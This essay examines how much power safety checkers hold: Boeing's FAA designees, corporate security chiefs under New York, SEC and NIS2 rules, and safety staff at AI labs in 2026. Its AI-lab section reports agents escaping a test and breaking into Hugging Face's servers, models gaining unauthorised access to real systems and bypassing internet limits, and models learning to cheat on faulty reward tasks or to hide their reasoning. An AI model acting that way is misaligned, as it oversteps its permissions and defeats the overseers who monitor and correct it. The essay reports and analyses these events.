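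In May 2025 the FAA renewed Boeing's overall authorisation for three years, as it had in 2022, instead of the usual five. In October 2026 it certified the 737 MAX 10, the first airliner to go through the full requirements of the 2020 law, according to AVweb's *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10*. These include stricter safety assessments and human factors evaluations. It will take years of service to show whether the aircraft is safer as a result, and longer to separate the effect of the designees' protections from that of the other changes.

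### What the signature needs

The dispatchers' case suggests that a checker can refuse an employer who pays them. At Boeing, the problem seems to have been less who paid the designees than who could change their pay. A project supervisor who decides a designee's pay rise, next assignment and place in the furlough ranking can put pressure on them without making a threat. Someone outside the project should therefore make those decisions, much as the Columbia board wanted NASA's safety staff to stop depending on programme money. The FAA could pay designees directly, which would separate them more clearly from Boeing, but many would still hope for a good job there afterwards.

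A refusal also has to be hard to get around. If managers can quietly find another designee to sign, or settle the matter with someone senior at the FAA, colleagues will learn that the first designee's judgement counted for little. Boeing could record every refusal and show it to anyone it later asks to approve the same thing. The FAA's managers would have to hear the designee's reasons before overruling the refusal, as the panel recommended for the FAA's own oversight team. Some refusals will be mistaken, so someone has to be able to reverse them, but that person should have to sign their own name.

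These protections would make it safer to refuse, but they wouldn't make designees respected. Designees will be respected only if designers want their advice before the design is finished, and the panel's account suggests that Boeing's reforms sometimes made this harder. The shortage of experienced designees also makes it harder, because an expert who signs documents all day has no time to help a younger engineer avoid a mistake. Boeing could treat several years as a designee as a normal step towards its most senior engineering posts. Good engineers would then have a reason to apply, and designers would know that the person reviewing their work might later lead it. Senior engineers outside the projects concerned would have to decide the promotions, or ambitious designees would have a new reason to sign.

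## Whether legal duties give security chiefs power or only blame

Boeing's designees can refuse to approve an aircraft, but few have much say in running the company. Security chiefs, by contrast, have executive titles, and many speak to the board, but they can rarely stop a product or make another department fix a flaw. Over the past decade, regulators in New York, Washington and Brussels have written rules on who is responsible for computer security, and US authorities have taken two security chiefs to court. The new duties may make boards listen to their security chiefs, or they may only make it clear in advance whom to blame for a breach.

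### The first security chief

In June 1994 the American bank Citicorp discovered that hackers had broken into its funds transfer system. According to SecurityWeek, the bank kept the break-in quiet until the FBI sought the main suspect's extradition from Britain. Early in 1995 a recruiter phoned Steve Katz, who worked at another New York bank, Morgan Guaranty, about a post at Citicorp. In ISC2's *First CISO Steve Katz Passes Away* (2023), Katz recalls that the post came with a title nobody had held before, chief information security officer.

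Citicorp told Steve Katz to build the best information security department in the world and to limit the damage from the hack, according to SC Magazine's *Security Risk Solutions LLC's Steve Katz on keeping things simple*. He learned only after accepting the job that the bank would announce the hack a month after he started, according to Cybersecurity Ventures. The press named him, and he remembered callers telling him that he had killed his career, but he stayed for six years.

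Katz told these stories decades later to publications that admired him, so some details may have been exaggerated. But other security chiefs also gained their influence from a disaster. A practitioner who knew Katz argues in ISACA's *Fifty Years of Information Security* that the profession won recognition only through repeated security failures. Katz saw security as a matter of business risk, and thought a security chief could be a pure businessman if he understood technology and had specialists around him.

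### Why security looks like a cost

Suppose a company spends £2 million a year on security and has a 5 per cent annual chance of a serious breach. Its finance director halves the budget, which doubles the chance to 10 per cent. A breach would cost £30 million, so the cut saves £1 million a year but adds £1.5 million to the expected annual loss. Yet in nine years out of ten there is no serious breach, and the finance director seems to have been right.

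Real security chiefs can't do this sum, because nobody knows the percentages. For *Perfect is the Enemy of Good*, Ruth, Rivera and colleagues (2025) interviewed 16 current and former US security chiefs, who wanted to measure risk in figures but couldn't. Their companies typically treated security as a cost centre, and the chiefs found it hard to say when they had spent enough. They had more success with the board when they showed where the company fell short of a published standard than when they listed its risks. A board can check such a gap against the standard instead of taking an estimate of risk on trust.

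Security also takes up other people's time. Hielscher, Menges and colleagues (2023), in *Employees Who Don't Accept the Time Security Takes Are Not Aware Enough*, held five workshops with 30 Swiss security chiefs and asked how long employees spent logging in each day. The answers ranged from no time to 15 minutes, and most of the chiefs admitted they had never thought about how much trouble this caused. The median employer in the group had 4,500 staff. If each of them spent 15 minutes a day logging in, the company would lose the work of about 140 people, and this loss would not appear in the security budget.

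So colleagues have some reason to be irritated. An article in Communications of the ACM describes product teams that regard security teams as "highly paid cowboys" who invent unrealistic dangers. The American security chiefs were more aware than the Swiss ones of the burden on colleagues. The Americans tried to avoid disrupting other people's work, and one thought that a company with a perfect security rating was probably spending too much.

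Security can also bring in money if customers insist on it, and executives will find it harder to dismiss a security chief as an overhead if she has helped to close a sale. One company in the American study obtained a certificate for handling payment cards, although it held no card numbers, because the certificate made things easier for its customers.

### What security chiefs say about their influence

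The interview studies are small, but all of them found that security chiefs have little power over the people who must act on their advice. Most of the systems that need repair belong to IT or engineering departments with their own priorities. The security chiefs Ruth and colleagues interviewed rarely had direct authority over these departments. Some waited until a department was upgrading a system for another reason, then asked it to include the security work.

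For *CISOs and Organisational Culture*, Ashenden and Sasse (2013) interviewed five security chiefs, from oil, banking, insurance, media and government. All five worked for organisations that followed recognised good practice, yet they struggled for credibility. They feared that colleagues saw security as an "impediment", and they wavered between giving employees orders and trying to win them over. Ashenden and Sasse suspected that this suited senior managers, who could appoint a security chief to satisfy the law and take on much of their responsibility, and then treat security as a technical subject that belonged to someone else. This is the clearest statement of the view that the job exists to take the blame, but Ashenden and Sasse interviewed no executives and inferred their motives from how the five security chiefs talked.

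For *Cyber security is a dark art* (2022), Da Silva and Jensen interviewed 15 security chiefs and six senior leaders, mostly at multinational companies based in Britain. The leaders accepted that they would never be experts and largely trusted the people who were. Da Silva and Jensen compare the security chief to a soothsayer, who reads signs that the ruler can't interpret and may lose his position if he misreads them. Several security chiefs thought that a serious failure would put their jobs at risk, and one said that dismissal was implicit in the role.

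The security chiefs therefore had influence, but it was fragile, because most boards can only judge whether a security chief seems to know what he is talking about. That also gives him a reason to keep the subject mysterious, and Da Silva and Jensen thought some of their participants acted on it. One of the researchers was a practising security chief and conducted all the interviews, which may have made participants franker but also made him more sympathetic to them. The fact that security chiefs expect dismissal doesn't show how often companies dismiss them.

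Most of the Swiss security chiefs said that their boards wanted to spend as little as possible, and that money came after a breach at their own company or a similar one. In the meantime, some won support with phishing simulations, in which a company sends its staff imitation scam emails and counts how many people click. One said that asking the board for time achieved nothing, but "if I show the phishing simulation numbers, then it works". The researchers had told the group that studies had not found that these exercises made employees better at spotting fraud. Rae and Provan call this kind of activity safety work, and it raised the security chief's standing whether or not it made the company more secure.

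According to Ruth and colleagues' summary, *Security Managers Are Not the Enemy Either* (Reinfelder, Landwirth and Benenson, 2019) found that security managers do care whether other employees can easily use security measures, but that their organisations have no structure for involving those employees in planning.

Some of the American security chiefs got money for projects by presenting them as legal requirements, which worked better than persuasion or fear because "you can't question it". At one company, senior leaders funded legal and contractual requirements first, and the security chief considered any funding beyond that an achievement. A regulator's backing therefore brings in money, but mainly for what the regulator has listed. Half of the participants thought such requirements helped security, and half thought they slowed it down or didn't go far enough.

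### What the rules require

Since 2017 New York has required the banks, insurers and other financial companies it licenses to appoint a security chief. NYDFS's *2023 DFS Cybersecurity Regulation* (2023) defines the security chief as a qualified person who oversees and implements the company's security programme and enforces its policy. Security chiefs don't have to pass an examination like the one for reactor operators. *Cybersecurity governance*, in the New York Codes, Rules and Regulations, allows the security chief to work for an outside provider.

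The New York Codes, Rules and Regulations require the security chief to report in writing to the board at least once a year on the main risks, how well the programme works and plans to repair serious weaknesses. This helps a security chief whose boss would rather the board didn't hear about a weakness. Urgent problems also require a prompt report, but it may go to senior executives instead of the board.

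New York considered going further. A draft described by the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit required the security chief to have "adequate authority", including the ability to direct sufficient resources to security. The final version left this out and instead required the board to confirm that management had provided enough resources, so security chiefs could make their case but others still controlled the money.

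The security chief must also sign a yearly statement to the regulator that the company has complied with the rules, or an admission that it hasn't. The company's highest-ranking executive must sign too, whereas a Boeing designee signs alone. A chief executive who has refused to pay for a required repair must therefore either admit that it hasn't been made or sign a false statement.

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees publicly traded companies, relies on disclosure. In July 2023 it voted three to two for new rules, as Mondaq's *SEC Adopts Final Rules On Cybersecurity Disclosure* reports. A company must report a security incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning important to investors. It must also describe each year how its managers handle cybersecurity risk and how its board oversees them. The rules don't require a security chief,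 but a company without one may be uncomfortable describing its arrangements to investors.

The SEC may weaken these rules. It has received a petition to rescind the incident-reporting requirement and published comments on the petition in *Comments on Joint Petition for Rulemaking* (2025). A&O Shearman's *The SEC's Public Company Agenda* (2026) also describes what appears to be a line-by-line SEC review of Regulation S-K, which contains the annual disclosure requirements.

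The European Union's NIS2 directive, adopted in 2022, covers most medium-sized and large organisations in sectors such as energy, transport and health. Article 20 requires their management bodies to approve the security measures, oversee them and take training. Member states must be able to hold those managers liable if their organisation breaks the rules on security measures. The authorities can fine the most important organisations up to €10 million or 2 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. As a last resort, they can seek to have the chief executive of such an organisation temporarily banned from managing it. Governments had until October 2024 to write the directive into national law, and many were late, so there is little experience of how it works.

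| | New York's financial regulation | SEC disclosure rules | NIS2 directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must there be a security chief? | Yes | No | No |
| What must the board do? | Oversee security and confirm that it has enough resources | Nothing specific, but the company must describe the board's oversight | Approve and oversee the security measures, and take training |
| Who is most exposed personally? | The security chief and the top executive, who sign the yearly statement | Anyone who misleads investors | Members of the management body |

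NIS2 does not mention a security chief, but it may give the role more power than New York's regulation does. The people who control the budget can be held liable under NIS2, so they will want competent advice on what to approve, as Perrow's theory would predict. But a nervous board might just ask its security chief for a document saying that everything is in order.

### Joe Sullivan and the breach that Uber hid

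Joe Sullivan, a former federal prosecutor, became Uber's security chief in 2015. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, was investigating an earlier breach at the company, and Sullivan testified to the agency in November 2016. Ten days later, hackers told him they had stolen data from Uber. They had copied records of about 57 million passengers and drivers.

Uber paid the hackers $100,000 through its reward programme for reporting security flaws and had them sign agreements that falsely stated they had taken no data. Uber did not tell the FTC. A new chief executive disclosed the breach a year later and dismissed Sullivan.

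In October 2022 a jury convicted Sullivan of obstructing the FTC's investigation and of concealing a felony. Prosecutors wanted 15 months in prison, but the judge gave him three years' probation and a $50,000 fine. An appeals court upheld the conviction in March 2025.

Many security chiefs saw Sullivan as a scapegoat, and they had some reason to. Uber's chief executive at the time knew about the payment, but prosecutors never charged him. A company lawyer who had worked on the agreements testified under immunity. But the jury convicted Sullivan for hiding the theft from an agency that was asking about Uber's security, not for the breach itself.

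### Tim Brown and the SolarWinds case

SolarWinds makes software that other organisations use to manage their networks. In December 2020 it disclosed that attackers had hidden malicious code in its updates, which as many as 18,000 customers had installed. The US government attributed the attack to Russia's foreign intelligence service. In October 2023 the SEC sued the company and its security chief, Tim Brown, for fraud, accusing them of telling investors that the company's security was better than they knew it to be.

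In July 2024 a federal judge dismissed most of the SEC's claims, including those about what SolarWinds disclosed after the attack. He let the SEC pursue its claim about a security statement that the company had published on its website long before the attack. In November 2025 the SEC dropped the whole case and gave up the right to bring it again. SolarWinds kept Brown in charge of security throughout, so security chiefs don't always lose their jobs after a famous breach.

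Sullivan's case was about concealing a breach, and Brown's was about misdescribing a company's defences. Neither man faced punishment merely for failing to keep attackers out. A security chief might warn the board in writing that an old server is dangerous, be refused a replacement, and later find that attackers have broken in through it. If she reports the breach honestly and has never told customers that the server was safe, the two cases give her little reason to fear legal punishment, though her employer may still dismiss her.

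That distinction ought to help security chiefs, because it gives them a good reason to refuse when colleagues ask them to keep quiet. But to argue that the company's public statements were false, the SEC also used internal messages and presentations in which Brown and his colleagues criticised its security. A security chief who reads that complaint may decide to put fewer warnings in writing, and boards can more easily ignore unwritten warnings. Regulators could reduce this problem by counting candid internal warnings in their authors' favour.

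### Rank, pay and access in 2025

Surveys differ widely on how senior security chiefs are. A 2025 survey of 500 security chiefs and 100 board members in ten countries, published by the security software company Splunk, found that 82 per cent of the security chiefs reported to the chief executive, up from 47 per cent two years earlier. A 2023 survey by the recruitment firm Heidrick & Struggles had put the figure at 5 per cent. Reporting lines could not have changed that fast, so the surveys must have reached different people or asked the question differently. Neither figure is a reliable guide to security chiefs in general.

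Comparisons within a single survey are more useful. In Splunk's survey, 29 per cent of security chiefs thought the security budget was adequate, compared with 41 per cent of board members. About a fifth of the security chiefs said that someone had pressured them not to report a compliance problem. In a 2025 survey of 1,600 security chiefs by Proofpoint, another security company, 64 per cent said that their board shared their view of cyber risk, down from 84 per cent a year before.

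IANS Research and the recruitment firm Artico Search, which both do business with security chiefs, found that the chiefs' pay in the United States and Canada rose by nearly 7 per cent in 2025, while security budgets rose by about 4 per cent. Companies may have respected their security chiefs more than their departments, or candidates may have wanted extra pay for the risk of dismissal or a lawsuit. Other security staff are under strain too. *Cyber Exodus* (2026) cites a study in which 44 per cent of 50 practitioners reported severe stress and burnout from work.

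Estimates of how long security chiefs stay in their jobs differ. A 2020 survey for Nominet, a British internet company, put the average at 26 months, close to the two years that people often quote. An academic study by Ruth and colleagues found that its 16 participants had been in their current organisation for an average of 4.3 years. The study wasn't done to sell a product, though two of the researchers worked at Google. The participants were experienced and were recruited partly through the researchers' own contacts, so they may have been unusually settled. They also hadn't left yet, so most of them would end up staying longer than the figure suggests.

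### Whether higher rank means fewer breaches

Kwon, Ulmer and Wang (2013) studied US companies between 2003 and 2008. Companies that included an IT executive in the top management team were less likely to report a security breach, as were those that paid their IT executives more. Companies were more likely to report a breach where IT executives' performance pay lagged further behind that of other executives. This fits the idea that rank gives people influence, which improves security. However, IT executives are responsible for keeping systems running as well as secure, so the result may not apply to security chiefs. Companies that promote IT executives may also be better managed in general.

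Higgs, Pinsker and colleagues (2016) examined breaches reported between 2005 and 2014 and found that companies whose boards had a technology committee were more likely to report a breach. The association came mainly from recently formed committees and weakened as the committees grew older.

Better detection could explain this. Suppose a company suffers ten intrusions a year and detects two of them. It then hires a capable security chief, who cuts intrusions to six a year and detects four of them. The company is safer, yet the number of intrusions it knows about has doubled. A stricter board might also insist on reporting incidents that the previous board would have kept quiet.

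Some boards may instead have set up a committee because their company had just had a breach or they expected one, much as Citicorp hired Katz. The older committees' better record fits both explanations, since the extra discoveries and the initial crisis would both subside over time. To tell the explanations apart, researchers would need a measure that doesn't depend on the company's vigilance, such as breaches that outsiders discover or how quickly a company fixes known flaws that anyone on the internet can see.

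### Microsoft ties pay to security

In 2023 hackers linked to China used a stolen Microsoft key to read email at 22 organisations, including the US commerce secretary's. The State Department, a customer, noticed the intrusion before Microsoft did. In April 2024 the Cyber Safety Review Board, a group of US officials and outside experts, concluded that Microsoft could have prevented the intrusion and called the company's security culture inadequate.

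Microsoft then decided that, from July 2024, security would determine a third of the individual performance portion of its top executives' bonuses. It also made security part of every employee's performance review and appointed deputy security chiefs within its product divisions.

This is close to what Perrow recommended. Product managers who need good security results have a reason to consult the security staff early, and the deputies are near enough to consult. The performance reviews may matter more than the bonuses, because they apply to the engineers who write the software.

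The amounts at stake for executives were small compared with their other pay. For the year before the new scheme, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, asked the board to cut his cash bonus because of the breach, and the board roughly halved it to $5.2 million. His total pay still rose by 63 per cent to $79.1 million, mostly in shares.

Microsoft has reported much security work since then, including the equivalent of 34,000 engineers working on it full-time, but it has not shown that linking pay to security made its products safer. In July 2025 attackers broke into hundreds of organisations through flaws in its SharePoint software, after Microsoft's first fix proved incomplete. One attack doesn't prove that the scheme failed, since much of the code was older than the scheme. Microsoft changed its pay rules only after an outside board had publicly criticised it, and in January 2025 the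 Trump administration dismissed that board's members.

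## Safety staff inside AI labs today

Microsoft tied pay to security after outsiders criticised it over a serious intrusion. In 2026, AI labs' own models carried out several serious intrusions. In July, AI agents (programs that use a model to carry out long tasks by themselves) escaped from a test at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, then checked its records and found three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems (Anthropic, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some of their work.

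AI labs' decisions give some idea of how much influence their safety staff have, but outsiders see only part of the process. Nearly all the evidence comes from the companies, journalists' sources or former employees.

### Researchers, testers, security staff and policy staff

Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* divides safety work into four areas. Security staff protect the models from theft, sabotage and manipulation. Safeguards staff try to prevent people from using the models for dangerous purposes. Alignment researchers try to ensure that the models don't cause harm on their own, and policy staff work on what governments should do. Labs also have testers who look for dangerous abilities and behaviour in models before release.

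Alignment researchers help to train the model, so they do some of the design. A tester, like Martin at the brake company, may see the product only when it is nearly finished. Alignment researchers therefore probably have more influence than testers, though nobody seems to have measured this.

A veto also doesn't help testers if their tests miss a model's bad behavior. Anthropic admitted in a later assessment of its incidents that its auditing before release had not revealed how badly its models could behave. A tester with the power to block the release would have had little reason to use it, like the safety staff who stayed silent during Columbia's last flight.

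### Who decides

Under the April 2025 version of the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy on severe risks, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards for a new model, and the company's leaders accept or reject the recommendation. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees their decisions, and OpenAI announced in 2024 that the committee could delay a release. In October 2026, former employees sent an open letter to the advisory group and the committee, among others, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*.

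In July 2026, OpenAI merged safety and research under a new vice-president as its head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, was leaving (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*). By the autumn, Mia Glaese was vice-president of research and safety. The Financial Times also reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI says the team still exists (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

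The merger follows only half of Leveson's advice. It brings safety staff closer to the people who build the models, but it doesn't make safety staff independent of whoever is responsible for the schedule. If one executive is responsible for both research progress and safety, she has to settle disputes between the two, and the board may never hear about them.

Anthropic has combined the roles differently. The 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which covers catastrophic risks, committed the company to having a Responsible Scaling Officer. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and the chief science officer, took over the post in October 2024 from another co-founder, the chief technology officer, according to *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*. Kaplan has standing in the company, but a chief science officer who rules on the safety of a new model is partly judging his own work.

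Anthropic also has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of outsiders who appoint some of its directors. In April 2026 the company gave the Trust the power to request an outside review of its risk reports and to approve the reviewers (Anthropic, 2026). It also promised the Trust regular briefings. These changes help the Trust find out about dangers, but they don't allow it to stop a release.

Google DeepMind's *Taking a responsible path to AGI* (2025) describes two of the company's councils. The AGI Safety Council, led by co-founder Shane Legg, analyses the risks of very capable AI and recommends safety measures. It works with a second council, co-chaired by the chief operating officer, which reviews projects against the company's principles. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* counts eleven companies besides Anthropic that have adopted similar safety frameworks.

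At OpenAI and Google DeepMind, the specialist groups advise executives, who make the decisions. The US military divides the work similarly, but it sets in advance which ranks may accept which risks.

### Pay, promotion, computing power and recruitment

There appear to be no independent figures comparing the pay or promotion of safety researchers with those of other researchers at the same lab. High pay would be an ambiguous sign of status anyway, because labs commonly pay staff partly in shares. Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #86*. Owning shares may make a safety researcher less eager to delay a product.

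Researchers need computing power to run large experiments, so a safety team's share of it is a more useful sign of the team's status at an AI lab than its budget. In 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured to a new team working on the control of future AI systems. Jan Leike, who led the team with the co-founder Ilya Sutskever, resigned in May 2024. He wrote on X that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power, and that safety had become a lower priority than products. Sutskever left in the same week, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Labs could easily publish the share of computing power that goes to safety research, but outsiders still have no reliable figures for it.

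Recruitment looks better for safety staff. In 2025 Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni led a paper on monitoring a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. Their co-authors included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. OpenAI later hired Korbak and Balesni, as one would expect of a lab that respected their expertise, but it dismissed them in October 2026.

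The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit organisation, argues that outside researchers hesitate to criticise Anthropic because they might want a job there or money from its leaders. The Center had organised a public statement against Anthropic, so it is not a neutral observer. If it is right, though, safety jobs at Anthropic have high status, and that status weakens outside checking.

### Earlier interviews with ethics staff

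The best interview evidence is older and concerns a different group. Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023), in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, studied employees whose job was to bring ethical concerns into product development at technology companies. They had trouble getting attention in companies centred on product launches, and their work was hard to express in the numbers managers used to set goals. Frequent reorganisations broke up the relationships they relied on, and they took personal risks when they raised problems.

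Two of these obstacles have clear parallels at OpenAI in 2026. One of its safety staff complained about the rush from launch to launch, and the company reorganised its safety work in July. Measurement may be less of a problem, since a tester can count how often a model breaks out of a simulated computer. But the ethics staff were studied in 2023 and dealt largely with products already familiar to their companies, so we can't learn from them how a lab treats someone who warns that its next model may be uncontrollable. Nobody seems to have done similar interviews with safety staff at the leading labs in 2025 or 2026.

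### When the labs stopped work

The labs' decisions in 2026 are better evidence of safety staff's influence than organisation charts are, because stopping work costs money. But a lab can pause work because safety staff insisted, because executives wanted to, or because outsiders were angry.

| Decision in 2026 | Stated or reported reason | Outside pressure at the time | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
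| Anthropic discards three days of a model's training (February) | The model was learning to cheat | None publicly known | Staff findings |
| Anthropic freezes changes to its training tasks for about a month (April) | Faulty tasks were arriving faster than staff could deal with them | None publicly known | Staff findings and executive choice |
| Anthropic moves about 150 product engineers (from April) | Its exposure to attack was growing faster than its defences | None publicly known | Staff authority, with executive support |
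| Anthropic pauses higher-risk training tasks for several weeks (summer) | Its models had entered real systems | Strong | Executive choice under pressure |
| OpenAI pauses some training for two weeks (August) | The attack on Hugging Face | Strong | Executive choice under pressure |
| OpenAI pauses most work on its most capable models (September) | An agent got around limits on internet access | Strong | Executive choice under pressure |
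| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra (September) | The model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope | Strong | Test results, executive choice and pressure |

The clearest case of staff authority is Anthropic's reassignment of its product engineers. In early April, Anthropic's security team directed a company-wide effort to strengthen its defences, which took priority over other work, including research, where necessary. Product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy, and product teams stopped developing most new features. Some researchers left model training for a while to work on safeguards and security. Each team had to meet strict criteria before it could return to its old work, and most had done so by early summer. This suggests that Anthropic does not see security as a mere cost centre.

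Anthropic's executives must have agreed, though, and the only detailed account is the company's own. Security staff protect Anthropic's most valuable property, its models, so executives had a commercial reason to listen to them. An alignment researcher who wanted to delay a profitable model might have had more trouble persuading them.

The effort also missed the tests that other organisations ran for Anthropic, and the July disclosures came from those tests. The earliest incident happened in April and went unnoticed for about three months. A letter from Rep. Casar's office pointed out that Anthropic began its review on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure.

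The April freeze came from a problem in reinforcement learning, a method that gives a model tasks and rewards it for success. If a task is scored incorrectly, the model can learn to cheat, and Anthropic thinks this contributes a great deal to bad behaviour. By the spring of 2026, the company was producing tasks faster than its system could vet them. It also found that some training runs had accidentally rewarded or penalised the model's chain of thought, which might teach a model to hide its reasoning. During the freeze, staff flagged more than 10 per cent of the tasks in use and put them back only after repairs. Every repaired task had to be certified again.

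A freeze gives the people doing the checks time to catch up. NASA's technical authority lacked that time when it collapsed in the MIT researchers' simulation. The new certification also gives Anthropic's reviewers something close to sign-off authority over training, although they had sometimes dismissed correct warnings from the automated monitors as false alarms.

OpenAI's pauses are harder to credit to its staff because they followed incidents that had become public or soon would. The first, which Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), came about a month after the attack. The second followed an incident on 20 September, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI's staff presumably investigated both incidents, but its published explanations don't show who asked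 for the pauses or resisted them.

A more encouraging case is GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI had planned to release in October but shelved after internal tests, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). The testers' results evidently mattered, but a company can act on a test without much regard for the person who ran it, and after the summer's incidents, executives had good reason to fear another. OpenAI also soon released another model, GPT-6.2 Astra, which was out by the day Anthropic went public in November, according to Zvi's *AI #195*.

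### Anthropic's change on pausing

Anthropic's 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pause development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. A safety researcher could cite this commitment in an argument with a product manager, much as some security chiefs got money by presenting a project as a legal requirement. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped the commitment. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

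Anthropic gave three reasons for revising its safety policy when it announced *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026). Its tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a threshold, governments had done less than it had hoped, and some of the strictest safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve alone. Under the new policy, Anthropic will set public goals, grade its own progress on them, and report regularly on the risks of its models.

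These reasons are serious, because if a rule demands the impossible, staff will spend their time finding interpretations that let the company carry on, and the people who administer the rule will lose respect. But Anthropic also concluded that the old policy had pushed it to build stronger safeguards, so safety staff have lost a tool that the company itself thought had worked. In April Anthropic clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought fit, so safety staff can still argue for a pause, but they now have to persuade the executives each time.

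The change may also have reduced staff's credibility outside the company. In a discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* on the forum LessWrong, one commenter recalled that Anthropic employees had almost always described the old policy as an explicit commitment that outsiders should hold the company to. This is one person's memory of private conversations, but if it is accurate, those employees were left in an awkward position, because they had vouched for a promise that only the company could keep.

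Anthropic's pause of training tasks in the summer shows that the company will sometimes stop training voluntarily. The pause lasted a few weeks and covered only part of the training, so we can't tell from it what the company would do if safety staff wanted to stop all training of a model for months while a competitor caught up.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October 2026, OpenAI dismissed the safety researchers Korbak, Balesni and Jasmine Wang. The most detailed account is a Wall Street Journal report, which Hindustan Times republished as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*.

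All three had argued for keeping models' reasoning visible to people. Balesni had helped write a proposal that companies should avoid designs that hide this reasoning, and he discussed the proposal with a board member and a senior executive. Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR, a non-profit that tests AI models and was investigating the Hugging Face attack. Glaese wanted to keep outside investigators away from the company's intellectual property, while Korbak worried that METR wouldn't see enough. OpenAI allowed a limited inquiry.

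In September a news site published design details of OpenAI's latest model. The company suspected a leak through Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher who had been helping METR. OpenAI's security team asked the three to unlock their phones and found that some of them had exchanged disappearing messages with Greenblatt. He denies giving confidential information to reporters, and the three deny sharing any with outsiders.

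They also say they were given different reasons for their dismissal. Korbak was told that he had used unapproved channels to talk to a third party. Wang was told that she had repeatedly opened an executive's email, although she says she had asked OpenAI nearly a year earlier to remove her access. In a statement reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), OpenAI's research leaders wrote that the three had broken clear policies on sensitive information, and that the investigation had found a "significant breach of trust" beyond what their letter described. The leaders denied that raising safety concerns played any part in the dismissals.

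Outsiders can't settle this. OpenAI may have evidence that it can't publish without revealing its designs or violating someone's privacy, and a lab needs to protect its secrets. But the three say they never received a written explanation, so their former colleagues have to guess which conversations with outsiders are safe. Korbak reports that some are now afraid to raise concerns. He has a stake in the dispute, but at least some of them have probably become more careful.

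The three had good access to senior people, and OpenAI's leaders wrote that they had "championed their voices". By most of the usual signs they had high status, but it gave them little protection once the company suspected a leak. Security staff, who also work to make AI safer, investigated them. A lab that strengthens its security team may therefore make work harder for its alignment researchers, who need to talk to people outside the lab.

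In an earlier, similar dispute, OpenAI dismissed the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024 over an alleged leak, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. He said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers.

### Leaving as a form of influence

Other safety staff left by choice. *AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) reported that researchers at both OpenAI and Anthropic resigned publicly in February 2026. David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, left in the autumn and published an essay in the Atlantic. According to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*, he argued that the labs weren't "nearly careful enough" and needed the layers of protection found at nuclear plants and busy airports. He thought new rules would not be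 enough because the problem was the culture.

Departures of safety researchers are weak evidence of low status. Mint's *Who is David Robinson?* lists ten other prominent people who left OpenAI in 2026, including the chief operating, revenue and marketing officers. Skilled researchers can also leave more easily than a Boeing designee, who loses the designation on leaving the company. Interpreting resignations would require knowing whether safety researchers leave more often than their colleagues, and the labs don't publish that.

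A resignation can also achieve what an internal objection couldn't. On 9 September the researcher Jacob Coxon announced that he had left Anthropic because he feared that AI could cause human extinction. *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes how public attention to the danger then rose sharply, and how within days the heads of leading AI companies were calling for a slowdown. Coxon's resignation can't account for all of this, because METR's report on the Hugging Face attack had appeared two weeks earlier.

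Wiblin argues in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* that staff objections work partly because labs are afraid of losing talented people and failing to attract others. He wants more employees to object, so he has a reason to emphasise the successes, but the mechanism is plausible. It gives safety staff some power that no policy grants them, provided that other researchers care enough to leave with them. That power may not last, because a lab that needs fewer researchers will have less to fear from a resignation. The labs are using AI for more and more of their research and, according to the Center for AI Safety, aim eventually to automate it entirely.

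## Which lessons carry over to AI labs

Like Robinson, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants AI labs to learn from older industries. His *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) proposes regulating the most capable models much as the FAA regulates aircraft. Outside testers would look for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. The government could block a model that failed these tests.

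The FAA can refuse to certify an airliner, but Boeing's designees still came under pressure. A government veto over AI models therefore wouldn't necessarily protect the person inside the lab who first says that a model isn't ready.

### How an AI lab differs from Boeing or a reactor

A Boeing designee compares a part with a regulation, but no equivalent regulation exists for an AI model. Illinois, the first US state to require outside audits of AI labs, tells auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", but these cover how to gather evidence, not how safe a model has to be. A representative of the trade group TechNet complained that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations", according to CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill*. Auditors can at least check whether a lab followed its own published policy, though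 this is only quality assurance.

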